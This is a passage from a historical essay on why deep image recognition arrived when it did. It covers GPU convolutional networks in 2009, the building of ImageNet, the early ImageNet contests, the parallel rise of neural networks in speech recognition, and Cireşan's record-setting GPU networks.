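Their program shows the benefit of shared memory. A picture is too large for the 16 kilobytes of shared memory, so each block loads a narrow strip, applies the filters, and then replaces two rows of the strip at a time. The filters are 8 by 8 pixels and move in steps of two, so each pixel falls under 16 filter positions. The program also computes eight output maps at the same time, so the card uses each pixel 16 × 8 = 128 times per load. As a result, arithmetic rather than memory access limits the program's speed.

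One of their largest networks took in four maps of 512 by 512 pixels and had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. A training step took 34.1 milliseconds per picture on the card and 3,752 on the processor, a 110-fold difference. Across all their tests, the card was 95 to 115 times faster. However, the processor's program used a single thread and was optimised only by the compiler. Tuned matrix routines had made Microsoft's convolutional networks up to three times faster, and this processor had four cores. Using both tuned routines and all four cores might have reduced the card's advantage to about tenfold, which is close to what Raina and colleagues measured against tuned code. That was still a large change from 2006, when a card was only about a third faster than good processor code.

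Scherer and Behnke tested their network on NORB, a set of grey-scale picture pairs of 50 toys in five categories, with 24,300 pairs for training and as many for testing. The error was 8.6%. They could not find a learning rate (the size of each weight update) that suited every layer, so they used a method that adjusts the rate separately for each weight. Some networks needed up to 10 megabytes of memory per picture, so the card could process only a few dozen pictures at once. To save memory, Scherer and Behnke combined each filtering step with the step that shrinks the resulting map.

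Uetz and Behnke did better with a less conventional network. Each unit takes input from a small patch, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. They trained the network with plain backpropagation from random weights and reached error rates of 2.87% on NORB, to their knowledge the best result at the time, and 0.76% on MNIST.

The two NORB results do not show that sharing weights was a mistake, because the networks differed in other ways. Uetz and Behnke also gave their network ready-made edge maps at several scales and shifted each training picture slightly at random, while Scherer and Behnke used raw pixels. But the convolutional network made three times as many errors as the other network from the same laboratory, which would have given a reader in 2009 little reason to think that convolutional networks were the best design for photographs.

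Uetz and Behnke also trained on real photographs. They took 50,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels from LabelMe, a public collection in which volunteers outline and name objects, and used 40,000 for training. Half of the images showed one of 12 kinds of object, such as a person, a car or a door, and the other half were random background. The network misclassified 16.27% of the test images. It processed about 570 images per second in training, so a pass through the training set took 70 seconds. They ran 1,000 passes, which comes to about 20 hours, although the error hardly changed after the first 100.

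The network was much faster than Scherer and Behnke's, which took 34 milliseconds per picture, but it also did much less work. Its first trained layer has two maps of 128 by 128 units, and each unit takes 16 values from each of seven input maps, which makes 3.7 million weights. Counting all the layers the same way gives about 8.5 million. Because the units share no weights, the network uses each weight only once per picture, rather than at hundreds or thousands of positions.

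### Searching thousands of designs

In *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*, Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) used the new hardware to try thousands of versions of a vision model in search of a good design, instead of training one large network. They did this because, they wrote, when a vision model fails, nobody can tell whether the idea is wrong or whether its makers chose bad settings, built it too small or trained it too little.

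A program at MIT and Harvard generated 7,500 models at random. Each had three layers of 16 to 256 filters. The models differed in filter size, in how strongly neighbouring units damped one another, and in many other settings. The filters adapted to unlabelled video. One set of videos showed computer-drawn cars and planes tumbling through space, another showed boats, and a third came from the TV series *Law and Order*. After training on 150 pictures of cars and 150 of planes, a support vector machine used each model's output to tell the two apart.

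The screening took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles, whose processors suited the same kind of parallel work. Pinto and colleagues had also written CUDA versions for Nvidia cards. They estimate that an ordinary program in MATLAB, a common language for scientific computing, would have needed more than two years on equally priced hardware, but they acknowledge that better code for conventional processors was possible.

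Scores ranged from 50%, which is chance level, to more than 80%. The best models then generally beat five leading vision systems on other tests, such as telling two people's faces apart. About one model in 500 was good. At that rate, trying 60 designs at random would have given an 11% chance of finding a good one. A pair of graphics cards could test that many in a little over a year if each run took a week. Researchers do not choose designs at random, but the figure shows why fast hardware was useful for more than getting a single result sooner. It also let researchers try more designs and build know-how.

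Pinto and colleagues searched only among models whose filters learned without labels, and each test had just two categories. They found settings that worked for these models, but their experiments could not have shown how well backpropagation would train a large convolutional network on many categories.

### Why 2009 did not produce AlexNet

Affordable hardware was approaching the speed of AlexNet's. The GTX 285 could in theory do 1.06 trillion FLOP/s, two-thirds of the speed of each card that AlexNet used. At 34.1 milliseconds per picture, Scherer and Behnke's large network would have needed about 11 hours for one pass through 1.2 million pictures, and six weeks for 90 passes. The Bonn group also had two desktop machines with eight GPUs each. If those GPUs were about as fast as the GTX 285, the two machines together had roughly five times the theoretical speed of AlexNet's pair of cards.

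Those machines were not yet a substitute for Krizhevsky's. Scherer and Behnke's program ran on one GPU, and they left using several for later work. Each card they tested had 1 gigabyte of memory, a third as much as each of AlexNet's. At six weeks per run, searching for good settings would also have been painfully slow. Still, a team that wanted to train a large supervised network on photographs could have started in 2009 and bought faster cards along the way.

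The lack of labelled photographs was a stronger obstacle, since ImageNet had only just appeared. On LabelMe, Uetz and Behnke's network misclassified 3.77% of its training images and 16.27% of new ones, a gap that more pictures would probably have narrowed. Some categories had very few examples, including tables, with only 192. But Uetz and Behnke did not use all the labelled objects they had found. They stopped at 40,000 training images mainly because larger sets might not have fitted in the computer's main memory, where the uncompressed pictures took about 10 gigabytes. This limit came from their software rather than a shortage of labels, and they planned to remove it by keeping the pictures compressed and unpacking them during training.

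No one had combined these approaches, either. Stanford's group trained large networks, but without labels. The convolutional network in Bonn was trained on labeled images of toys, and Scherer and Behnke wrote that whether such networks could handle high-resolution photographs was still largely unexplored. CUDA was only two years old, and all four papers appeared in the same year, so these groups had little time to learn from one another.

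### Whether unsupervised learning delayed AlexNet

AlexNet used no unsupervised pre-training. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected it to help but left it out to keep their experiments simple. With hindsight, the work on deep belief networks looks like a detour, and some of the evidence against it was available at the time. The best digit result in Hinton's own comparison came from a supervised convolutional network. In 2009, Uetz and Behnke set what they believed was a record on NORB using only backpropagation and random starting weights, but said they planned to add unsupervised pre-training. Stanford's group had a fast convolution routine but did not report using it with labelled data. Ng later pursued the same unsupervised aim at Google on a far larger scale.

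The argument about bits was also too pessimistic. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so ImageNet's 1.2 million labels supply 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of AlexNet's weights. MNIST's labels had supplied about an eighth of a bit per weight for the deep belief network. Anyone who treated the argument as a strict limit would have expected AlexNet to fail. AlexNet did overfit, but its makers brought the overfitting under control.

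Hinton defends the detour in his Nobel lecture. He calls restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes" because they helped researchers move from thinking that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and were not needed afterwards. He had reason to favour this view, since he invented the training method and was accepting a prize for related work. But the method did produce results outside his field. In 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used it to recognise fragments of speech better than existing systems, and leading speech groups then took in students from his laboratory.

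AlexNet came from Hinton's laboratory, where students learned to train deep networks during the years of pre-training. Without some success to show, Hinton would probably have attracted fewer students. This effect can't be measured, but it makes a net delay of several years from pre-training hard to believe.

The supply of labelled photographs further limits how much earlier the breakthrough could have come. If all these groups had switched to supervised convolutional networks when CUDA came out, they could have broken records on digits and toys sooner, and perhaps persuaded others to follow. But they would have had no collection of a million labelled photographs to train on before 2009. Until then, learning from unlabelled pictures was sensible given the data researchers had.

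## Labelled data for images and for speech, 1992–2011

Speech recognition is a useful comparison for judging how much the lack of labelled photographs delayed AlexNet. Speech researchers had large transcribed collections from the early 1990s, including Switchboard, a set of about 2,400 recorded telephone conversations. If a lack of data had been the main obstacle for images, deep neural networks should have overtaken older methods in speech many years before AlexNet. They did so only one to three years before it, between 2009 and 2011.

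### Image collections before ImageNet

Most vision researchers in the 2000s worked with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labelled pictures. The dataset sizes below come mainly from *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the collection, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which gives the contest's history.

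| Collection | Pictures | Categories | Drawback for training a large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 (2004) | about 9,000 | 101 | usually 15 to 30 training pictures per category |
| PASCAL VOC (2010 edition) | 19,737 | 20 | few categories |
| LabelMe | about 30,000 | about 200 | volunteers chose their own names for objects |
| Lotus Hill (2007) | about 50,000 | about 200 | available only for purchase |
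| Tiny Images (2008) | 80 million | tens of thousands | unchecked labels, 32 by 32 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 (2009) | 60,000 | 10 | 32 by 32 pixels |
| ImageNet, first version (2009) | 3.2 million | 5,247 | |
| ILSVRC training set (2010) | 1.26 million | 1,000 | |

Tiny Images had about 80 million pictures, more than ImageNet ever did. Its makers sent every word in WordNet, a large dictionary database, to image search engines and kept the results without checking them. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25% of the pictures were correctly labelled. That would be 8 to 20 million pictures, but nobody knew which ones. The pictures were also only 32 by 32 pixels, while AlexNet's input was 224 by 224, which is 49 times as many pixels.

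Deng and colleagues tested how much these defects mattered. Their program recognised animals in 16 categories by finding the 100 most similar pictures in a collection and counting their labels as votes. It did better with checked pictures than with unchecked ones of the same small size, and a method that compared details at full resolution did substantially better still. Wrong labels might have affected a neural network differently, so the test doesn't prove that Tiny Images was useless for training one. Krizhevsky and his colleagues in Toronto made CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images by having students pick out 6,000 correct pictures for each of ten categories.

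### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had made Caltech 101 as a doctoral student. She searched for pictures with Google and, according to Understanding AI, checked them herself over a few months. She noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied collections. After moving to Princeton in January 2007, she set out to collect pictures of every kind of object people commonly encounter. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that there were about 30,000 such kinds.

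ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which groups words that share a meaning and has around 80,000 groups of nouns. Because each group stands for one meaning, pictures of river banks and pictures of financial banks would go in separate categories. WordNet arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal.

Li's team then collected candidate pictures from several search engines. Only about one result in ten was correct, and an engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team ran several queries for each category. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a small, slender dog of the greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates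 per category on average, enough to yield the 500 to 1,000 good pictures they wanted for each.

Checking the candidates was the expensive part. Li first planned to pay undergraduates. In *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng (2017) show the calculation behind that plan. It assumes 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, three people looking at every picture, and a speed of two pictures per second:

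40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds ≈ 19 years

Understanding AI reports a similar figure, more than 18 years, as the time the project would have taken with student labour. But the arithmetic gives the time for one person working around the clock. A hundred students could have finished in about 1,700 hours each, which is most of a year of full-time work. The main difficulty was paying for 167,000 hours of labour, which would have cost $1.7 million at an assumed wage of $10 an hour.

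The team next considered having a program do part of the checking. They gave up the idea because a collection labelled by machine could only match the best programs of the time, and they wanted one that would help researchers improve on those programs.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon had opened in 2005 where people do small tasks for pay, solved the problem. Li's team showed each worker a set of candidate pictures, the definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and asked which pictures contained the object. Workers made mistakes and often disagreed about fine distinctions, so several people judged each picture.

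The number of votes depended on the category. For each category, at least ten workers first judged a sample of pictures. From their votes, Deng and colleagues calculated how likely a picture was to be correct after any combination of yes and no votes. Two yes votes gave a confidence of 97% for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", and a third raised the latter to 90%. The system then collected votes for each picture until it reached a confidence level that the researchers had chosen. If they had chosen 95%, two yes votes would have been enough for "cat", but "Burmese cat" would have needed more than three.

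A separate group of people checked pictures from 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy and found that 99.7% were labelled correctly. The first published version covered 12 branches of WordNet, including mammals, vehicles and furniture. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010, and the collection eventually grew to 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Li writes that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" to pay for it.

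### When a million labelled photographs became practical

ImageNet depended on WordNet, image search and cheap labour through Mechanical Turk. WordNet's makers described it in 1990, Google introduced its image search in 2001, and Mechanical Turk opened in late 2005. Li's team published ImageNet about two years after starting the project, so a team that began when Mechanical Turk opened could have finished around the start of 2008. ImageNet therefore appeared little more than a year after the earliest date anyone could have built it in the same way.

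Someone who already knew how to build AlexNet might have been able to label the images without Mechanical Turk. AlexNet needed 1,000 categories rather than 40,000, so the labelling would have taken one-fortieth of 600 million seconds, or about 4,200 hours. At $10 an hour, that would have cost $42,000. Fifty students could have done the work in two or three weeks.

This estimate is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out searching, downloading, supervision and hard categories. Li's experience with Caltech 101 suggests a much slower pace. If she spent 500 hours over her few months of checking, a million pictures at that rate would take about 55,000 hours and cost more than half a million dollars. An ordinary research grant could have covered the low estimate, but the high one would have needed an unusually committed backer.

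People would also label pictures for free if the task was enjoyable. In the ESP game, two strangers looked at the same picture and tried to type the same word. Players labelled millions of pictures this way, although the public could get only 60,000 of them. One weakness was that players in a hurry typed "bird" more often than "sparrow". Still, the game shows that a group with enough ingenuity could have found many people to label pictures.

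The supply of pictures also limited how early this could have happened. Caltech 101 had about 90 pictures per category, and search engines in 2002 probably could not have found ten times as many for each of 1,000 categories. Flickr, the photo-sharing site that later held billions of pictures, opened only in 2004. A group that started in 2004 or 2005 with a good budget could plausibly have had a million labelled photographs by 2006 or 2007. Without hindsight, though, the cost was hard to justify before Mechanical Turk.

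### Two contests that no network won

ImageNet attracted little attention at first. Its 2009 paper appeared at a conference as a poster, without a talk. Li then turned part of the collection into a contest, and from 2010 anyone who registered could download the training images.

More than 150 people or groups registered that year, and 11 teams entered, according to ImageNet's organisers. Their baseline program had a top-5 error of 80%. The winner, a team from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers, reached 28.2%. Xerox Research Centre Europe won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both winning teams used hand-designed image features and trained support vector machines to classify images from those features.

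Xerox's method first cut each picture into many small patches. A fixed formula turned each patch into a list of numbers, for example by recording the directions in which brightness changes. The program had already grouped typical patches into clusters, and for each new picture it recorded how the patches differed from the centre and spread of every cluster, producing a list of numbers called a Fisher vector. With 256 clusters and 64 numbers per patch, a Fisher vector would contain 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 1.2 million pictures would fill about 157 gigabytes, so compression was an important part of Xerox's entry. A separate support vector machine for each category then scored every picture.

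This method learns the clusters and the final scores from data, but not the formula for describing a patch. A convolutional network learns that formula too, so more training pictures could change more in a network than in Xerox's system.

Some teams entered several times, and their results show how much this approach had improved. The table gives top-5 error rates, in percent, reported by Russakovsky and colleagues.

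| Team | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2 | | |
| Xerox (with INRIA in 2012) | 33.6 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6 | 36.0 | 26.2 |
| University of Amsterdam | | 31.0 | 29.6 |

Li remembers the 2011 winner as barely better than the 2010 winner, and wondered whether she had lost her bet on data. However, the Tokyo team cut its error by 18 percentage points in two years, and Xerox cut its own by 8 in one. Teams were catching up with the leader, but the best result among them moved only from 28.2% to 26.2%. The comparison is rough because the organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added many dog breeds, which may have made the 2012 contest harder.

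In ImageNet's list of the 2010 entries, only a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology mentions a neural network, which it used to shrink a set of hand-designed features. The team finished last, with an error of 98.8% according to the list and 78.7% according to Russakovsky and colleagues. Neither figure is much evidence about neural networks, because this one was not given the pixels. A team from MIT included Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had written his doctoral thesis on deep networks under Hinton. Even that team combined several sets of image features with conventional classifiers, and it came fifth with an error of 54.4%.

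The contest's design also favoured existing methods. The ImageNet announcement of 2010 offered a baseline program and ready-made descriptions of every picture, so that as many people as possible could take part. At least two teams built their entries on these descriptions, which meant they didn't need the pictures themselves. Anyone who wanted to train a network had to process the pixels with code that hardly anyone had. The amount of data was also a burden for teams using existing methods. The University of California, Irvine, trained on only 400 pictures per category, although every category had at least 668.

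So a winning network did not appear as soon as the data was public. In Hsu's account, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet in 2011, about a year after the first contest. If Krizhevsky had started when the first contest's pictures came out and still taken a year to tune the network, he could have entered the 2011 contest, which had a deadline of 20 October according to ImageNet's page. On this reckoning, the delay between the data's release and AlexNet's victory was made up of one year before the Toronto team started and one year spent finding the right settings.

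### Speech recognition had labels by the million

A speech recogniser of the 2000s divided a recording into frames, usually 100 per second, and described each frame with a few dozen numbers. It represented a word as a sequence of phones, the separate sounds of speech, and each phone as a sequence of states, such as its beginning, middle and end. A hidden Markov model specified which states could follow each state, and a Gaussian mixture model estimated how well each frame fitted each state. The recogniser then searched for the best-fitting sequence of words.

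A neural network can replace the Gaussian mixture. It takes a frame with its neighbours and gives a probability for every state. Researchers had tried this in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the idea was as old as LeCun's convolutional networks.

Such a network needs a label for every frame, but people don't have to write the labels. An existing recogniser uses the transcript to determine which states must occur and in what order, then finds the most likely moment for each. An hour of transcribed speech thus yields 360,000 labelled frames. TIMIT, a collection of recordings of people reading short sentences, was released in 1993 and has about three hours of usable training speech. That gives roughly 1.1 million labelled frames, almost as many as ILSVRC has training pictures.

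A labelled frame of speech is less useful for training than a labelled photograph, because it closely resembles the frame before it and often comes from the same speaker as thousands of others. Speech researchers nevertheless had millions of labelled examples more than 15 years before vision researchers did. Transcribing a conversation could provide labels for thousands of frames with much less effort than labelling them one by one, and there was no comparable shortcut for photographs.

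In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained a network on TIMIT with one GPU of an Nvidia Tesla S1070. It had four hidden layers of 2,048 units each and a smaller fifth layer. Each pass through the data took about 5 minutes during unsupervised pre-training and 13 during backpropagation. The network got 23.0% of phones wrong, against 24.4% for the best earlier method. In *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010), Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues reduced the error to 20.5%.

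TIMIT is small and its speakers read clearly, so results on it left open whether the method would work on real speech. George Dahl tested this as an intern at Microsoft. *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* by Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) describes a network trained on 24 hours of people asking their phones for businesses and places, with background noise, music and many accents. The network got 30.4% of the sentences wrong, compared with 36.2% for the best conventional system.

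Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft then trained deep neural networks on more than 300 hours of Switchboard. Their paper, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), reports that the share of wrong words in a test of telephone speech fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

| | Training speech | Older method's error | Network's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
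| Mohamed and colleagues | about 3 hours | 24.4% of phones | 23.0% | 6% |
| Dahl and colleagues | 24 hours | 36.2% of sentences | 30.4% | 16% |
| Seide and colleagues | more than 300 hours | 27.4% of words | 18.5% | 33% |

The networks' advantage was larger in the tests with more training speech. This fits the view that networks make better use of data than Gaussian mixtures do, although the three tests measure different things and the methods improved between them. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, November 2012), a joint overview by four research groups, reports that deep networks had beaten Gaussian mixtures on a variety of tests, sometimes by a large margin.

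### Why speech still had to wait

Since data had been available for so long, something else must have held speech recognition back, and computing is an obvious candidate. Dahl's network took in 11 frames of 39 numbers each, had five hidden layers of 2,048 units, and chose among 761 states, which required 19.2 million weights. At 100 frames per second, 24 hours of speech contain 8.6 million frames, and the researchers ran backpropagation over them 12 times. At six FLOP per weight and frame, this takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A 1990s workstation running at 10 million FLOP/s would have needed 38 years.

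One round of backpropagation took 16.8 hours on Dahl's graphics card, an Nvidia Tesla C1060. Unsupervised pre-training took another 62 hours, and the best result required a second round of backpropagation, so training took about four days in all. Dahl and colleagues found the card about 30 times as fast as the processor alone in their setup, which implies roughly four months without it. Better code for the processor would probably have shortened that, as it had in earlier comparisons.

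Computing power was still scarce, even with the card. Microsoft had 2,100 hours of these recordings, but Dahl and colleagues trained the network on only 24. At the same pace, training on all of them would have taken almost a year. The team also stopped at five hidden layers because training already took so much computing, even though each added layer had improved the result. They could not easily spread the work over several computers. They had more data than they could use, as one would expect if hardware was the bottleneck.

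The older method, a basic Gaussian mixture system, gained little from extra data. It got 62.9% of sentences right with all 2,100 hours of speech, only 2.5 points more than with 24 hours. Most of the additional transcripts came from users confirming the recogniser's output, and about 10% of these were wrong, which may have limited the gain. The network got 69.6% right with just 24 hours.

However, computing does not explain the whole delay, because a much smaller network also beat the older method. On the recordings the researchers used for tuning, the best conventional system got 65.5% of sentences right, and a network with a single hidden layer and no pre-training got 68.0%. Adding four more layers and pre-training raised that by only 2.3 points.

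The small network worked because of the choice of states. In an early version, each state was a part of a phone, whatever the sounds around it, and a network with one hidden layer got 59.3% right. That was worse than even the basic Gaussian mixture system, at 62.9%. Speech researchers had long known that a sound changes with its neighbours, and their conventional systems used separate states for different contexts. When Dahl and colleagues gave the network these states, its score rose to 68.1%. This change required only know-how, since the recordings and hardware stayed the same.

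The single-layer network has 2.4 million weights, about an eighth as many as the large one. Training it with twelve passes through 24 hours of speech takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The gaming card that Steinkraus, Buck and Simard programmed in 2005 ran at about 1.4 billion FLOP/s, so it could have trained this network in about 13 days. A speech group that knew which states to use could therefore have beaten the conventional systems around 2005, with hardware costing a few hundred dollars. The improvement would have been smaller than Microsoft's in 2011, and nobody knows whether it would have persuaded the field to try deeper networks.

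### How far the comparison applies to images

Speech recognition was easier for neural networks than image recognition. Dahl's speech network took in 429 numbers at a time, while AlexNet took in about 150,000 (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The speech network's layers were fully connected, so the researchers could use an existing matrix library for graphics cards, whereas Krizhevsky had to write fast convolution code himself. The speech network also replaced only one part of a working recogniser, which still supplied the labels, the language model and the search for the best sentence, while AlexNet had to do the whole task itself, starting from raw pixels.

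These differences make it unlikely that images would have come first if both fields had had plenty of data. With ImageNet in 1993, vision researchers would have had the same slow workstations as speech researchers and a harder problem. They might have trained small networks on shrunken pictures, and perhaps learned more about good designs. They would still have needed much faster hardware to train a network of AlexNet's size.

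The two fields were connected, however, because Hinton's laboratory worked on both and had its first successes with GPUs in speech. After the 2009 results, Hinton told a conference audience of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. The similar dates may partly reflect when one laboratory learned to train deep networks on GPUs. If another group had learned this earlier, speech recognition could have changed sooner, and vision might have followed once the labelled images existed.

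The lack of labelled photographs plausibly delayed AlexNet by a year or two. If a million had been available in 2007, Hinton's students or the group in Bonn could have started working on them around 2009, when the speech experiments began to work. They would still have had to find the right settings on slower graphics cards than Krizhevsky's, so a win in 2010 or 2011 is more likely than one in 2009.

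## Cireşan's record-setting networks on graphics cards, 2010–2011

Dan Cireşan came closer than any other researcher to building AlexNet before 2012. He worked at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, under its director, Jürgen Schmidhuber. Between 2010 and 2012, their group trained networks with backpropagation alone, on some of the same gaming cards that Krizhevsky used, and set records on several of the small image collections that researchers used to compare methods.

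### Plain networks without pre-training

In 2010 many researchers still expected backpropagation to fail on a deep, fully connected network that started from random weights, because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. If each layer halves the signal, only a thirty-second is left after five layers, so the weights in the lowest layers barely change. The deep networks that worked either shared weights, which left fewer to train, or had gone through unsupervised pre-training. Cireşan and three colleagues wondered whether deep, fully connected networks without pre-training just needed more training. A weak signal still moves the weights in the right direction, and a graphics card could run the extra training steps.

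*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* describes how Cireşan and colleagues trained five fully connected networks on MNIST using a single GTX 280, the card that Raina and colleagues had used at Stanford.

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
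| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous records, both set by convolutional networks, were 39 and 40 errors. A difference of four digits could easily be due to chance, but plain backpropagation had at least matched more elaborate methods, one of which used pre-training. Depth alone did not explain the result, since the nine-layer network made more errors than the five-layer one, which had more weights.

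The graphics card trained networks about 40 times as fast as the computer's processor, so training the best network on the processor would have taken more than six months. Cireşan and colleagues acknowledged that using parallel instructions could in theory speed up the processor by up to four times. Even then, a single run would have taken almost seven weeks.

### Distorted digits in place of more data

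Because a network with 12 million weights was likely to overfit 60,000 digits badly, the program distorted every training digit in a new way before each pass. It gave each pixel a small random shift and smoothed the shifts so that neighbouring pixels moved together, which bent strokes much as an unsteady hand would. It also stretched or shrank the digit by up to 15 or 20%, and rotated or slanted it by up to 15 degrees. For ones and sevens, which are easy to confuse, the limit was 7.5 degrees.

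Each distorted digit keeps its label, so the program could produce unlimited new labelled examples. Cireşan and colleagues counted more than 10¹⁵ weight changes in training each network. For the largest network, this implies at least 80 million distorted digits, or about 1,400 versions of each original. AlexNet's training later used 108 million images, counting repeats.

A follow-up experiment shows how much the distortion contributed. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained seven networks with a single hidden layer of 800 units on the original digits and seven more on distorted ones. Distortion cut the average error from 1.80% to 0.69%. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt at Microsoft had already reached 0.70% in 2003 with a network of this size, using the distortions they had invented. By this comparison, distortion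 removed 1.1 percentage points of error, and the larger, deeper network that the graphics card made practical removed another 0.34.

In the same paper, Cireşan and colleagues tested committees, which average the outputs of several networks. They trained seven copies of their best design, six on digits squeezed or stretched to different widths and one on the originals. The individual copies had error rates of 0.35 to 0.52%, while the committee's was 0.31%. Because their training digits differed in shape, the copies tended to make different mistakes, and averaging cancelled some of them.

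Distorting training images can replace extra data only where the programmer knows which changes leave the label correct. Slanting a handwritten 4 gives another usable example of a 4, but bending a photograph of a dog cannot show another breed, or the same dog from behind. Distortion therefore helped a great deal with digits but could not replace a collection like ImageNet.

### A flexible convolutional network

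In January 2011 the group moved on to classifying photographs and images of toys, using a convolutional network described in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). Earlier programs at Microsoft and in Bonn had restricted the network's layout to suit the hardware. The group's program let the researchers choose the number of layers, the filter sizes and the connections between maps, so they could compare many designs.

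Their computer had two GTX 480 cards and two GTX 580 cards. These newer cards automatically kept recently used numbers in a fast cache, so the researchers no longer had to manage shared memory by hand. Moving the program from a GTX 285 to a GTX 480 made it two to three times faster. The program ran 10 to 60 times as fast as a compiler-optimised program on a CPU, with the largest gains on the largest networks.

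Sending errors backwards was the hardest part to run in parallel. A unit in one layer feeds several units in the next. If each of those sent its error back, several threads would have to add to the same number, one at a time. Cireşan and colleagues instead gave each earlier unit a thread that collects the errors from the units it feeds.

For example, a filter five units wide might move two steps at a time along a row of inputs numbered from zero. Output x then covers inputs 2x to 2x + 4, so input 10 feeds outputs 3, 4 and 5, which cover inputs 6 to 10, 8 to 12 and 10 to 14. The thread for input 10 reads the errors of those three outputs, multiplies each by the filter weight that links it to input 10, and adds the products. It then multiplies the sum by the slope of the unit's non-linear function and writes the result for input 10 only, so no two threads write to the same place in memory.

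The network used max-pooling to shrink its maps between convolutional layers, keeping only the highest value in each small block. If four neighbouring units have the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, max-pooling passes on 0.9, whereas the averaging in LeCun's early digit network would have given 0.3. A strong match with a filter survives even if the matches around it are weak. Cireşan and colleagues cite a 2010 study from Behnke's group in Bonn, which found that max-pooling could speed up training and improve accuracy on new pictures. Laboratories were now learning from each other's work, which they had hardly had time to do in 2009.

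The other units used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off for large positive and negative inputs. As before, the program changed the weights after every image.

The network's error rate on MNIST was 0.35%, the same as that of the group's plain network. On NORB it was 2.53%, compared with 2.87% for Uetz and Behnke. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten categories, it was 19.51%, compared with an earlier best of 20.40%.

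The NORB record depended on preparing the images. With the raw images, the network's error rate averaged 7.86%. Shifting the training images by up to 5% reduced this to 4.71%, and adding fixed filters that detect contrast reduced it to 2.53%. Rotating and stretching the images seemed to make the results worse, probably because these changes suit flat digits better than solid objects seen from different angles.

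On CIFAR-10, shifting the training pictures slightly cut the error from 28.87% to 20.26%. Larger networks helped much less. Going from 100 to 300 maps per layer made each pass take almost five times as long but lowered the error by only 0.75 percentage points, and 400 maps did no better than 300. With 50,000 training pictures, more computing had nearly stopped improving this design's results.

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber improved the result without more labelled pictures. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), they used a deeper network and stronger distortions. Single networks reached about 16% error, and a committee of eight reached 11.21%. The 2011 plateau therefore came only partly from the number of labelled pictures, since the network design and the distortions also contributed.

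### The traffic-sign contest

The group's best-known result came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a contest held in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), who ran it, describe the results in *Man vs. Computer*. They filmed about ten hours of driving and cut out 51,840 pictures of signs in 43 categories. Since they kept 30 frames of each sign, the pictures showed only a little over 1,700 different signs.

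In the online round in January, IDSIA's best entry identified 98.98% of the signs correctly and one by Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun 98.97%, according to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. IDSIA's entry combined convolutional networks with ordinary networks that used hand-designed features. For the final in August, the group dropped the hand-designed features and used a committee of 25 convolutional networks, each trained in about two hours.

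| Entrant in the final | Error |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
| Best individual person | 0.78% |
| Average person | 1.16% |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 1.69% |
| Random forests (many decision trees that vote) | 3.86% |
| Simple linear classifier with hand-designed features | 4.32% |

The average human score came from 32 people who each labelled about 400 pictures. The organisers got the best individual score by giving eight people a trial and having the most accurate one label all 12,630 test pictures. IDSIA's committee made less than half as many errors as the average person and about 70% as many as the best person. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that the task was unfamiliar to people, who normally see signs in traffic rather than as small, sometimes blurred cut-outs.

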